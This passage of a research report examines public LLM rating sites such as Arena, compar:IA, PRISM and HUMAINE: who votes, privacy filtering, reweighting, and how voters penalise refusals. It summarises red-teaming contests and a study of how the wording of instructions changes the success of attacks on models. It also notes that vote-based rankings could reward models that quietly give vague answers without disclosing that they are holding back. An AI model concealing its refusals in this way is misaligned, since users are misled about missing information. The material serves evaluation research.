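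*e*<sup>*p*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*p*</sup> + *e*<sup>*m* + *q*</sup>).

A player with a score of 2 has an even chance against a model and a prompt that each score 1. If the prompt's score drops to 0, the player's chance rises to 73%. Adding the two scores together also reduces the data needed. With 20 models and 100 prompts, LMSYS would need to estimate only 120 scores, plus one for each player, instead of a separate score for each of the 2,000 combinations.

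This is a sensible way to allow for skill, and a site that collected attacks on more serious subjects could use it too. We can learn little about harm from the game, because a rude word hurts hardly anyone, and LMSYS didn't claim otherwise. It wrote that models that are easy to persuade are more controllable, not worse, and that this could be good or bad depending on the use.

Prize contests have used more serious targets. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public challenge with the UK's AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 unnamed models to carry out 44 kinds of harmful behaviour, and succeeded 62,000 times (Gray Swan, 2025). The prizes totalled $171,800, less than $3 per success. A general site could not expect to collect that much evidence on 44 chosen harms by waiting for visitors to bring them up.

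About 3.4% of the attempts succeeded. This figure doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, and it understates what a determined attacker can do, because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes using red teaming to identify failures and field testing to find out to what extent they occur in regular use. A public rating site with ordinary visitors is closer to a field test, provided it has enough visitors for rare failures to appear.

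Volunteer red teaming and fixed tests can be combined. Gray Swan (2026) has a community of more than 23,000 red teamers and uses their challenges to spot new attacks and develop fixed tests, which it then runs repeatedly on many models.

### Suggesting a subject

A gentler approach is to let participants write their own prompts but guide their choice of subject. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked paid participants to have two conversations of each of three types. In unguided conversations, they could talk about anything. In values-guided conversations, they were asked to discuss something that was important to them or represented their values, such as work, religion or family. In controversy-guided conversations, they were asked to discuss something people in their community, culture or country would disagree about. Of the 8,011 conversations,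 3,113 were unguided, 2,460 values-guided and 2,438 controversy-guided.

The values and controversy instructions had the intended effect. Participants with no guidance tended to talk about recipes, travel and popular culture. The values instruction produced more conversations about relationships, job searches and religion, and the controversy instruction produced more about abortion, gender and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Climate change was the only subject identified by Kirk and colleagues that had no significant link to the type of conversation.

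The ranking of models also changed. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. A site that added more sensitive prompts might therefore reorder its leaderboard even if the models and voters stayed the same.

PRISM's conversations reflect participants' own concerns more than a fixed list of attacks does, but they aren't quite natural, because someone who wanted a recipe had to think of a controversial topic instead. They also contain little that is overtly harmful. Kirk and colleagues put the toxic share at 0.06%. An argument about abortion shows how a model handles disagreement, but not whether it would tell someone the lethal dose of a drug. To get more conversations that test for dangerous answers, a site could change the instruction to something like, "Ask about a decision you would hate to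 get wrong." That would probably bring in questions about medicines, debts and custody disputes without asking anyone to attack the model.

Volunteers may ignore such an invitation. PRISM paid its participants and gave them a quota of each type. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that visitors to the French government's site use its optional prompt suggestions for less than 6% of queries.

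### How instructions change what red teamers find

Any site that asks for risky prompts has to decide how to word the request. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people and 190 on automation. The instructions ranged from one line to several hundred words. Some asked for any bad behaviour, while others named a single risk and defined it in detail.

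The researchers then tested the effect of these differences, using AI agents instead of people as the attackers. They took instructions from five real exercises for people, including Anthropic's 2022 study, and rewrote each set for every combination of three kinds of harm and three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker produced 100 attacks from each version, the researchers ran them against five models, and an AI judge decided which had worked. Some runs failed, leaving 20,812 of a possible 22,500 results.

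| Harm named in the instructions | Success with the broad harm named | With a narrower type | With one specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people's autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

More detailed instructions made attacks less successful for autonomy and physical harm, but the most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm. One reason may be that some models have strong defences against the most notorious physical dangers, so instructions that name one direct attackers to where those defences are strongest.

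Attacks also succeeded at different rates depending on the length of the instructions, with 18.0% succeeding for short instructions, 14.9% for medium ones and 19.2% for long ones. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions contained examples (21.7% against 14.4%) and less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1% against 18.7%). These last two results are less certain, because each of the five original exercises either included these features throughout or left them out, so some other difference between the exercises could be responsible.

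The researchers estimate that a typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. So one exercise may find more failures than another because of its instructions as much as the models it tested. Feffer and colleagues conclude that organisers should publish or at least describe their instructions, and that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that participants weren't asked to look for.

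Whether people would respond the same way is unknown. A volunteer might get bored by a long brief that an AI agent follows. If the finding about definitions did carry over to people, it would be a problem, because a site needs to define harm if it wants its raters to agree. A site could avoid this by giving the definition only to the people judging the answers, but in a battle they are usually also the people writing the attacks.

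### Warnings, consent and filters

When a site looks for harmful text, somebody has to read it. Lin and colleagues labelled ToxicChat themselves instead of hiring crowdworkers, partly because the messages might contain personal information. They made sure everyone knew about the toxic material and had agreed to see it before starting. People still have to read such material when the attacks are automated. The attackers in Feffer and colleagues' experiment were programs, but the researchers who checked the output had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm.

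They were professionals who had chosen the work. A public site has less control over who takes part, and can't see when a visitor is upset. At a minimum, it could say what kind of text is coming before showing it, let people exclude subjects, and show helpline details beside anything about suicide. Letting people opt out affects the results, because people who have experienced self-harm may be the most likely to skip battles about it and also the best judges of the answers. It still seems worth doing, but the site should report how many people skipped each subject.

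Projects that collect conversations also need permission to use them. Arena's users consented to publication by accepting the terms of use, and compar:IA has visitors tick a box about reuse of their data before they start. PRISM went further. It had approval from an ethics board, got informed consent from every participant and checked that they were adults. Even then, consent covers only the person who gives it. A parent can agree to publish a conversation about a child's fever, and someone can agree to publish one about wanting to read a partner's messages, but neither the child nor the partner has agreed.

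Sites can also use filters to stop harmful requests or answers before anyone sees them, but the filters of 2023 would have missed most of them. Zheng and colleagues tested chat models as moderators on 110 hand-picked messages, mostly toxic ones that OpenAI's filter had missed. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-4 scored 0.71 and an updated version of the filter scored 0.36. Llama 2 scored zero because it refused nearly every request to classify a message. The team also trained a small model. It scored 0.65, and a site could run it without sending users' messages to another company.

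Today's filters are presumably much better, but a better filter makes the shortage worse if the site uses it to block prompts. If it blocks every question about overdoses, voters never get to compare answers to those questions. For research, it makes more sense to use the filter to send risky conversations to adults who have agreed to judge them.

### Publishing harmful text

A log of successful attacks helps developers fix their models but also helps other people repeat the attacks. LMSYS promised to release the data from RedTeam Arena after a short delay for responsible disclosure, so that developers would hear about the weaknesses before the public did. Feffer and colleagues don't publish their raw attacks and answers. Researchers and the affected developers' safety teams can request them, and Feffer's team promised to notify the developers before any release.

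A delay works best when the developer can change the model in the meantime. A company that runs its model on its own servers can update it for everyone at once. If people have already downloaded the weights, the old version stays in use however long the researchers wait, which is an argument for restricting access permanently in the worst cases.

Other teams decided that openness mattered more. Zheng and colleagues left unsafe conversations intact so that others could study them, and Kirk and colleagues released PRISM unmoderated. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that ToxicChat could help someone train a toxic model or find prompts that get past a filter. They published it anyway because several chatbots then relied on filters that the team had found unreliable, but they required people to request access through a form.

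### What a privacy filter removes

Personal data calls for a stricter rule, because a delay doesn't help the person whose details get out. compar:IA takes a cautious approach. The site doesn't require an account or ask for names, but visitors can type anything they like. Before publication, an AI model checks each conversation for personal or sensitive information. If it finds any, Termignon and colleagues drop the whole conversation, along with its votes and reactions. This removes about 5% of conversations. Anyone who spots personal data that the filter missed can report it through a public form, and the team removes it by hand.

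The team considered masking the sensitive words instead, but judged the risks too high for now. Masking can miss something, distort the meaning, or leave enough detail to identify the person. It can also make the answer impossible to judge. For example, a parent may give a child's age, weight and other medicines. Those details may identify the child when combined with a rare illness and the name of a village, but nobody can tell whether the dose was right without them.

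Termignon and colleagues give a smaller dataset as the drawback of their policy. For safety research, bias in the dataset may be a bigger problem, because people reveal most about themselves when they need help with something serious.

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 conversations, 3,000 ask for health advice. (compar:IA's real share of health prompts is also about 3%; the rest of this example is invented.) The filter removes 5,000 conversations, including 900 of the health ones, because those users described their symptoms and medicines. The site loses 5% of its data overall, but 30% of its health conversations and about 4% of everything else.

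The 2,100 health conversations that remain aren't typical of the 3,000 either. They still include general questions such as "What is the maximum dose of paracetamol?", which have standard answers that most models get right. They no longer include messages like the one about the child with the rare illness, which require the model to put several facts together and where a mistake could hurt somebody. An analyst with only the public data would probably overestimate how safe the models were on health. The same could happen with messages about suicidal thoughts or violence at home, which are full of personal details.

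compar:IA need not publish those conversations. The team gives researchers restricted access to the raw dataset, and they could measure how much the filter distorts the public version. The site could also publish a table showing how many conversations the filter removed on each subject and how their votes divided, leaving out subjects with only a few. This would show users of the public data where the gaps are without revealing what anyone wrote.

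## Who turns up to rate, and how to correct for it

Most people never visit a rating website, and their absence leaves out far more conversations than privacy filtering does. Those who do visit are self-selected, so their views may differ from those of chatbot users in general.

Visitors also decide whether to vote, how often, and what to ask, so the ratings may underrepresent the parent with the feverish child or miss them entirely. The parent might never have heard of the site, or might read the dose and close the page without voting. A parent who does vote probably votes once, while a hobbyist may vote fifty times. A parent who knows that the site publishes conversations might ask about the child somewhere else.

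### Who visits

Kilcher and colleagues surveyed contributors to OpenAssistant, a volunteer project from 2023, by announcing a survey on its channel on Discord, a chat service. The 270 people who answered were about 2% of the more than 13,500 volunteers. Of those who answered, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Their education and knowledge of AI varied widely, and about 40% had never contributed to an open-source project before. The researchers warned that the survey favoured Discord users and the most active contributors. The true share of men among the volunteers could be quite different from 89%, though an even split would be surprising.

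Publicity also affects who takes part. Spanish was one of the two dominant languages on OpenAssistant, and Kilcher and colleagues attribute this to well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning who had promoted the project.

The French site compar:IA attracts different users. The Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate opened it in October 2024 to teach the public about chat models and to collect French-language data. It works much like Arena, but visitors can also react to single messages and afterwards see an estimate of the electricity used. By 7 February 2026, Termignon and colleagues had counted more than 300,000 visitors and 250,000 votes, and the site offered 104 models. About 89% of prompts were in French.

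Schools and universities use the site heavily. Pix, a national online service for learning digital skills, has built it into a course on AI, and the team expected more than 1.5 million students to use it through the course in 2026. That is about five times the number of people who visited the site in its first 16 months. If they came, most of that year's raters would be students, and a change in the site's leaderboard might reflect the change in voters more than any change in the models.

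Termignon and colleagues believe that people already interested in AI or digital tools are overrepresented among their visitors, and that outreach through schools and institutions reinforces this. They can't measure the imbalance because the site doesn't collect visitors' age, job or education.

### Who votes, and why

Most visitors to Arena don't vote. *GameArena* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that only 4% of a week of the site's conversations from August and September 2024 included a vote, well below the share that Arena's 2026 totals imply. The people who don't vote probably aren't a random sample of visitors, since somebody who got the answer they came for has no particular reason to stay and vote.

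Hu and colleagues also paid 100 people to try both Chatbot Arena and games the team had designed to test models' reasoning. In one, the model had 20 yes-or-no questions to guess what the player was thinking of. On average, more than 70% of participants liked the games, while 45% enjoyed voting on Chatbot Arena. The team was testing its own product and gave people sample questions for Arena, which must be duller than asking something you want to know. Even so, the result suggests many people wouldn't vote for fun.

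Those who do vote must have other reasons. On Arena, free access to expensive models is presumably a big attraction, but visitors can enjoy it without voting. OpenAssistant gave volunteers points and ranked them on daily, weekly and monthly leaderboards. In its survey, 62% of respondents found the tasks enjoyable and 41% found them repetitive, yet more than 95% were glad to have contributed. For these people, helping to build something open may have mattered more than fun. compar:IA offers no payment, points or badges, so its voters come out of curiosity or because a teacher sent them.

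These motives could well affect judgements of harm. A student who compares answers for a class discussion may look for faults that somebody who wants help with an essay would ignore. Nobody seems to have tested this on a public site.

### The heaviest voters

When every vote counts equally, a person who votes fifty times has fifty times the influence of a person who votes once. *Designing an open-source LLM interface and social platforms*, a workshop paper proposing a community site for evaluating models, makes this objection to Chatbot Arena. It adds that centralised sites tend to represent their active users and sideline everyone else. The paper contains no measurements, so it doesn't show how big the problem is.

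The influence of heavy contributors seems to vary between sites. On OpenAssistant, a small number of people contributed a significant share of the data, and Kilcher and colleagues warned that this probably gave their values and interests too much weight. On SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard run by Scale AI, occasional users supplied most of the data. According to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), about 60% of participants took part in three or fewer battles, and people with fewer than 20 accounted for 95.3% of all battles. Scale AI verifies its users and allows each person one account, so people voting under several names probably don't distort these figures much.

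A site can reduce the influence of heavy voters by capping the number of votes it counts from each person, or by dividing the weight of each vote by the number that person cast. It doesn't need to know anything else about voters, but it does have to recognise them when they return, which compar:IA can't do because it keeps only short-term session identifiers.

### What people choose to ask

PRISM, the study with guided and unguided conversations, shows how much people's backgrounds affect what they ask. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries. Kirk and colleagues grouped the opening prompts into 22 subjects and checked whether age, gender, ethnicity, religion or place of birth predicted which subjects participants raised. Women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, older participants asked more about elections and travel, and participants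 from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did.

People's backgrounds seem to have a real but modest effect on what they ask. About 11% of the links the researchers tested between background and prompts were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. But people from different backgrounds often asked much the same thing. In 84% of the clusters of very similar prompts, the participants were at least as mixed as a random draw would have been.

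The setting may matter more. Termignon and colleagues think people withhold confidential and work-related questions from compar:IA because the site may publish them. They also suspect that some visitors type short prompts to test the models, when at home they would bring a real task.

Health questions may be an example. They make up 3.2% of prompts on compar:IA. In HUMAINE, a study of paid participants who also chose their own subjects, 12.9% of conversations were about health, more than any other subject (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*). The exact ratio is unreliable because the two teams classified subjects differently and school use skews compar:IA's prompts towards science and education. But a gap that wide suggests that balancing the ages of a site's visitors wouldn't be enough to bring in the missing questions about doses and symptoms.

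### Who calls a conversation unsafe

Who turns up to rate matters for safety mainly because people disagree about harm. To measure how much they disagree, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*) gathered far more ratings of each conversation than the usual three to five. In these conversations, people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe.

The larger part of DICES has 990 conversations with about 70 ratings each, from 173 people in India and the United States. The smaller part has 350 conversations with about 120 ratings each, from 123 people in the United States who all rated every conversation. The researchers later excluded 19 of the 123 for poor work. Raters answered 24 questions about each conversation in the larger part and 16 in the smaller, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. If a rater answered "yes"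 to any question, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. The gap between women (61%) and men (55%) was much smaller.

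If those percentages held more widely, a majority of five randomly chosen White raters would call the conversation unsafe about 25% of the time, compared with about 84% for five Black raters. The percentages are uncertain, because they come from only 48 people and the researchers picked the conversation to illustrate their point. The 34-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points.

Across all 1,340 conversations, the differences were less clear-cut. Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race or ethnicity alone after holding the raters' other characteristics constant, but combinations of characteristics mattered more. They estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to withhold a "safe" rating. The estimate for East Asian women is rough because the sample had only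 24 East Asian raters, including men. The researchers also report a strong effect of age, but contradict themselves on its direction. In the text, they say that "safe" ratings fell by about 35% with each step up in generation, but in a figure caption they say that "unsafe" ratings fell with age.

Some disagreements between experts and the public were larger than the average differences between groups of raters. Aroyo and colleagues had safety specialists judge the 350 conversations, and their verdict differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30% of cases, while the reverse happened in only 4%. The conversations were deliberately provocative, so these figures wouldn't apply to everyday chats. But the crowd's tendency to rate as safe what experts considered unsafe is worrying for a public site, because reweighting lay raters by age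 or ethnicity wouldn't give them specialist knowledge.

PRISM shows that rankings can also change with who is rating. Among 21 models, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower with participants in the United States than it did overall, the smallest Llama 2 model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Participants were rating how good the answers were, not how safe they were. Some of this movement is noise, since Kirk and colleagues found that drawing random samples of 100 people was enough to reorder the top ten.

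### Reweighting the votes

If a site knows which groups its voters belong to, it can adjust for having too many from one group. It gives each vote from a group a weight equal to that group's share of the target population divided by its share of the votes.

In this invented example, 1,000 people each vote once on models A and B. Enthusiasts cast 80% of the votes but make up 10% of the people whose views the site wants.

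| | Enthusiasts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 800 | 200 |
| Prefer A | 560 (70%) | 80 (40%) |
| Share of votes | 80% | 20% |
| Share of target population | 10% | 90% |
| Weight of each vote | 0.125 | 4.5 |

The raw result is 640 votes for A, or 64%. The weighted result is

0.10 × 70% + 0.90 × 40% = 43%.

B now wins, though neither group has changed its mind. The site has stopped giving enthusiasts' votes the same weight as those of the other raters, who represent far more people.

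This correction makes the result less precise, because 200 people now provide 90% of it. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted votes that would give about the same precision. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares:

(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² = 1,000² / (800 × 0.125² + 200 × 4.5²) ≈ 246.

So the 1,000 votes give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 246. The margin of error around the 43% is about six points either way, compared with three for a simple random sample of 1,000. That is only just small enough to support B's lead. If the site reported votes about medicines separately, it would soon have too few voters who weren't enthusiasts.

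The same arithmetic can correct for what people ask. A site could weight health prompts to match their share of ordinary chatbot use, even if it knows nothing about its visitors. It would still need a reliable figure for that share and enough votes on health prompts to weight up.

### When reweighting fails

Reweighting assumes that the people in each group who took part resemble the members of that group who did not. Suppose the 200 non-enthusiasts in the example were mostly students whose teachers had sent them to the site, and that non-enthusiasts in general would prefer A 60% of the time. The true figure for the target population would then be 61%. The raw result of 64% would be off by 3 percentage points, and the reweighted result of 43% would be off by 18.

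Nobody can detect this from the votes alone. Weighting by characteristics closely connected with the judgement helps, but for harm these may be hard to find. Someone who has cared for a suicidal relative may judge an answer about self-harm very differently from another person of the same age, gender and education, but a site that weighted by those three characteristics would treat the two as interchangeable.

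A site that records nothing about its users can't weight their ratings by personal characteristics. Termignon and colleagues say this prevents them from correcting for imbalances on compar:IA or telling whether a particular group is behind a result. They chose not to ask for personal information because registration puts people off and creates privacy risks. They may later add optional questions, such as how familiar people are with AI. The answers would be useful, but the visitors who chose to respond would be another self-selected group.

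A simpler check would be to ask a small random sample of visitors two or three questions before they see any answers, and to record how many decline. If enthusiasts and newcomers voted alike, the site's operators could worry less about the mix of visitors. If the two groups differed as much as in the invented example, the operators would at least know that the headline figure depended on who took part.

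### Whose views should count

Even a perfect correction depends on which population the site chooses to match, and the census isn't always the right choice. In an imaginary country where one person in eight is Black and everyone else answers as the White raters did, only about 40% of people would call the chatbot's reply in the lynching conversation unsafe. A site that weighted its raters to match that population and went by the majority would label the conversation safe, even though most Black raters, who have the most reason to object, called it unsafe.

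Kirk and colleagues found a similar problem with model choice. They repeatedly drew a panel of participants, used its average ratings to pick a model, and checked how well that model suited other people. Models picked by panels of 100 White Americans seemed to suit the American sample as a whole better than those picked by representative panels of 100, but they suited people who weren't White less well. No model suited everybody. When the most popular one appeared in the opening round, usually alongside three others, participants chose it at most 45% of the time.

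One pharmacist is better at spotting a wrong dose of paracetamol than a hundred raters who perfectly match the census. Representation matters most when the harm depends on how people react to an answer, as with insults or political bias. In those cases, the site should publish results for each group alongside the average.

### Paying for a balanced sample

HUMAINE is probably the most thorough attempt to get a balanced sample for this kind of comparison. Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research, ran it with 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Petrova and colleagues set quotas for 22 groups: three age bands, four ethnic groups and the main political affiliations in each country. Participants chose their own subject, exchanged at least three messages with two unnamed models, and then picked a winner or a tie on five questions. The task typically took about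 15 minutes and paid £9 an hour.

The researchers estimated a general score for each of the 28 models, then adjustments for how much each group liked it more or less than average. They combined these as

population score = *θ* + (*a* + *e* + *p*) / √3,

where *θ* is the general score and *a*, *e* and *p* are the adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, averaged using each group's share of the population. Dividing by √3 keeps the three adjustments together on the same scale as one.

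This requires much less data. In the United States, three age bands, four ethnic groups and three political groups make 36 combinations, but the method needs only ten adjustments per model. However, it can't represent a combination whose ratings differ from what the separate adjustments add up to, such as the East Asian women in DICES.

Age made the most difference. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. A site used mostly by people in their twenties would have ranked it higher than a site used mostly by older people.

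On one of the five questions, about "Trust, Ethics & Safety," 65% of the answers were ties, compared with only 10% for the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be equally safe, or that people find safety hard to judge in this setting. They favour the second explanation, because ordinary conversations seldom give a model the chance to do anything unsafe. Recruiting a balanced sample solved the problem of who votes but not the shortage of risky prompts.

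The ties don't show that the models were equally safe when safety mattered. The question also combined safety with reliability, transparency and ethical conduct, so even the 35% of answers that favoured one model may have had little to do with harm. Petrova and colleagues recommend judging safety with conversations designed around sensitive subjects and high-stakes advice.

Paid participants are self-selected too. They signed up with a company that pays people to do online studies, and may include few people who dislike computers or have no spare time. PRISM also recruited through Prolific, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their sample, which included only English speakers, was still disproportionately White, Western and educated. Prolific has a commercial interest in showing that volunteers aren't good enough, although its arguments against relying on them are sound.

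### Free models in exchange for votes

Scale AI's SEAL Showdown, launched in September 2025, falls between a public site and a paid panel. It gathers votes from people who do other work for the company. They get free access to leading models through a chat app, which occasionally offers them a choice between two answers mid-conversation. Janie Gu, a product manager at Scale AI, told Bloomberg that voting was unpaid and that contributors saw the free access as a perk (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025).

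In the launch post, *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, Gu (2025) criticised popular leaderboards for relying on hobbyists and promised "representative rankings". Showdown's users come from all over the world, with 32.3% from Asia, 25.0% from North America and 20.4% from Europe. But Scale AI reports that 88.6% have a degree, only 7.4% are 55 or older, and the median age is 31, so even if they are not hobbyists, they do not represent the general public.

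Scale AI has an advantage over compar:IA here because it verifies users' age, education, profession and country, so it can reweight their votes. But the adjustment would be drastic. Only 5.1% of users had no education beyond high school. If the share in the target population were 50% (an invented figure), each of these users' votes would have to count nearly ten times, and 1,000 weighted votes would be only about as precise as 194 unweighted votes from a representative sample. Gu instead published separate rankings for different groups. For example, ChatGPT led among users aged 30 to 50, while Gemini tied with ChatGPT and Claude among those over 50.

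Showdown also handles skipping better than Arena does. Users can decline a comparison before they see either answer, so the answers can't influence who declines. But Showdown doesn't have users rate harm, so its careful records of who voted can't show which groups found an answer dangerous.

### The case for volunteers

Paid raters would be expensive at the scale of a public site. At HUMAINE's rates, a 15-minute task costs £2.25 before fees, and paying that much for each of the 9.2 million votes on Arena's text leaderboard would cost more than £20 million. Each vote involves two models, so the 427 models on the leaderboard average about 43,000 votes each. In March 2026, Scale AI's Showdown leaderboard listed 26 models with between about 7,400 and 23,800 votes each. HUMAINE participants did more than click once, but no research budget is likely to match the volume of ratings on a popular public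 site, and detecting rare harms requires many ratings.

Volunteers can also bring questions that matter to them, whereas paid HUMAINE participants had to think of something to discuss for at least three messages. An AI monitor checked for single-word replies and sudden changes of subject, and Petrova and colleagues removed people after three warnings. These rules are a sensible way to discourage low effort in a paid study, but real users often send single words and change the subject. Kirk and colleagues warn that crowdworkers' incentives may differ from those of people who come to a chatbot with a need of their own.

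Visitors who need an answer can judge things that a paid panel can't easily judge, such as whether advice about a sick child was clear enough to follow in the middle of the night. But paying raters can bring in second opinions from people the site would otherwise miss. With the visitors' consent, a public site could pass its riskiest conversations to a paid panel that included people from the groups most affected, and also to a pharmacist when the question was about a dose. At HUMAINE's rate, five ratings for each of 1,000 conversations would cost only about £11,000 if each rating took 15 minutes, and less if reading a finished conversation was quicker, though the pharmacist would charge more.

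## How voters treat refusals

In many answers that matter for safety, the model refuses to give information that an expert could check, such as a drug dose. Voters on Chatbot Arena have seen thousands of these refusals, and they usually preferred the other answer.

### Nearly 50,000 battles

The most detailed evidence comes from *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025). Pasch kept the 49,938 of 57,477 Chatbot Arena battles in which the user sent only one prompt, because people in longer chats may have changed their request or tried to get round a refusal.

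Pasch identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "as an AI model," labelling 3,500 answers from the matching battles by hand, and using them to train a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories). The classifier distinguishes ethical refusals, technical refusals, and disclaimers, which raise a concern but attempt the task anyway. An example of a disclaimer is a statement that the model doesn't encourage gambling, followed by the betting formula. Pasch counted a refusal as ethical if it gave both ethical and technical reasons. A bare "I cannot help with that request" in reply to a question about hacking also counted as ethical, though it gives no reason.

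| Type of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When the other model gave a normal answer, ethical refusals won 4% of the time and technical refusals 13%. In the invented vote on reading a partner's messages, 40 out of 100 people preferred the refusal, which is far higher than either rate. Disclaimers did much better than refusals, and those that raised an ethical concern won 27% of their battles against normal answers.

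The many ties are hard to interpret because the data have only one category for votes without a winner. A voter who disliked both answers is recorded the same way as one who was happy with either. Some ties must come from battles in which both models refused and the voter saw little difference between the answers.

The classifier matched the hand labels on 88% of answers it hadn't seen. The test sample was rich in refusals, whereas the full data are mostly normal answers, so the classifier may make different mistakes there. If it mislabelled 1% of normal answers as ethical refusals, those answers would make up about a third of that category. But normal answers win far more often, so these errors would make ethical refusals look more popular than they are.

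Models that refuse a lot might also lose for other reasons. Pasch therefore estimated the penalty for refusing while controlling for which model wrote the answer, what kind of answer its opponent gave, how long both answers were and how closely they matched the prompt. With these controls, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37.5 percentage points, and a technical refusal lowered it by 21.4. The estimate for ethical refusals is larger than the raw gap of 28 points, probably because refusals are often paired with other refusals, which are easier to beat than answers.

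Pasch suggests that people accept "I don't have access to live prices" as a limit of the tool, but see an ethical refusal as a judgement on their motives. The votes don't include reasons, so this is a guess, though a plausible one. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found that most models gave ethical justifications that shifted the blame onto the user.

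### Which refusals did better

Voters were a little more forgiving of refusals when the request was plainly risky. Of the 2,655 ethical refusals, 796 followed prompts that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged. These won 11% of their battles and lost 43%, so they still lost about four times as often as they won. The other 1,859 won 7% and lost 55%.

Refusals of hateful requests won most often, at 17%, but that is only about seven wins out of 41. Pasch's table lists identical win, loss and tie rates for sexual content and violence, even though one category has 42 refusals and the other has 234, so some of these rates may be a copying error.

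Ethical refusals won more often when they were longer or more similar to the prompt. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) in length went with a win rate nine points higher, and the same increase in similarity went with a gain of 1.6 points. For technical refusals, the gain for similarity was 2.5 points, and length made no clear difference.

Pasch concludes that models should avoid stock phrases and offer reasons or alternatives. This is sensible advice, but the votes don't show that lengthening a refusal would help it win battles. Longer refusals may do better because they contain something useful, such as a helpline number. Refusals also tend to be short, so adding a standard deviation of length could turn many of them into a different kind of answer.

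### Refusals in controlled experiments

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested the wording of refusals directly. They recruited 480 people in the United States and gave each person eight requests on sensitive subjects, each with a motive to imagine. For a request for classic jokes, the innocent motive was to collect them for a coffee-table book, and the malicious one was to rework them to offend people. Participants then read an answer the researchers had prepared in one of five styles and rated it on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, appropriateness and frustration.

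| Style | What the answer did | How people received it |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Gave specific, complete help | Best |
| Partial compliance | Gave general information without usable detail, and didn't mention holding anything back | Best of the alternatives |
| Refusal with explanation | Declined and gave a reason | In between |
| Redirection | Declined and offered related information | In between |
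| Direct refusal | Declined without elaboration | Worst |

The style of the answer affected ratings far more than the user's motive, which explained almost none of the variation. People preferred full compliance even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. Partial compliance reduced positive ratings less than half as much as a direct refusal did.

That result supports giving partial help, but the kind Zheng and colleagues tested has a drawback. They defined partial compliance as a deliberately vague or incomplete answer, with no statement that the model was refusing. This hardly matters for a request about jokes, but a parent who gets a vague answer about paracetamol may think there's nothing more to know. Voters may not notice the omission either, so a site that relies on their votes could reward models for hiding their refusals.

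Technical refusals are open about what's missing, and people dislike them for it. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 599 people each read 18 answers to general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some answers were true and some false, and most groups also saw refusals. People were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then refusals. Yet they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, so they at least partly sensed that something was wrong.

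This makes the fever example more worrying. A parent might vote for the wrong dose without fully believing it, because a doubtful number can still feel more useful than none. The participants hadn't asked the questions themselves, so a real parent might be more careful. But the participants' order of preference fits the votes on Arena.

Nahar and colleagues also found that explaining a refusal helped only when refusals were rare. Seeing a system sometimes say it couldn't answer didn't increase participants' trust in its other answers. A model that declines when it's unsure therefore leaves users less satisfied on those questions without making them trust the rest more.

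### What refusing costs on the leaderboard

A rough calculation shows how much the penalty could matter for a model's rank. Suppose two models are equally good, so each wins half of its battles against the other. One then starts refusing some prompts, and its refusals win 12.5% of the time, which is 50% minus Pasch's estimate of 37.5 points. If it refuses 3% of prompts, its overall win rate is

0.97 × 50% + 0.03 × 12.5% = 48.9%.

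On Arena's scale, a win rate of *w* corresponds to a gap of 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(*w* / (1 − *w*)) points.

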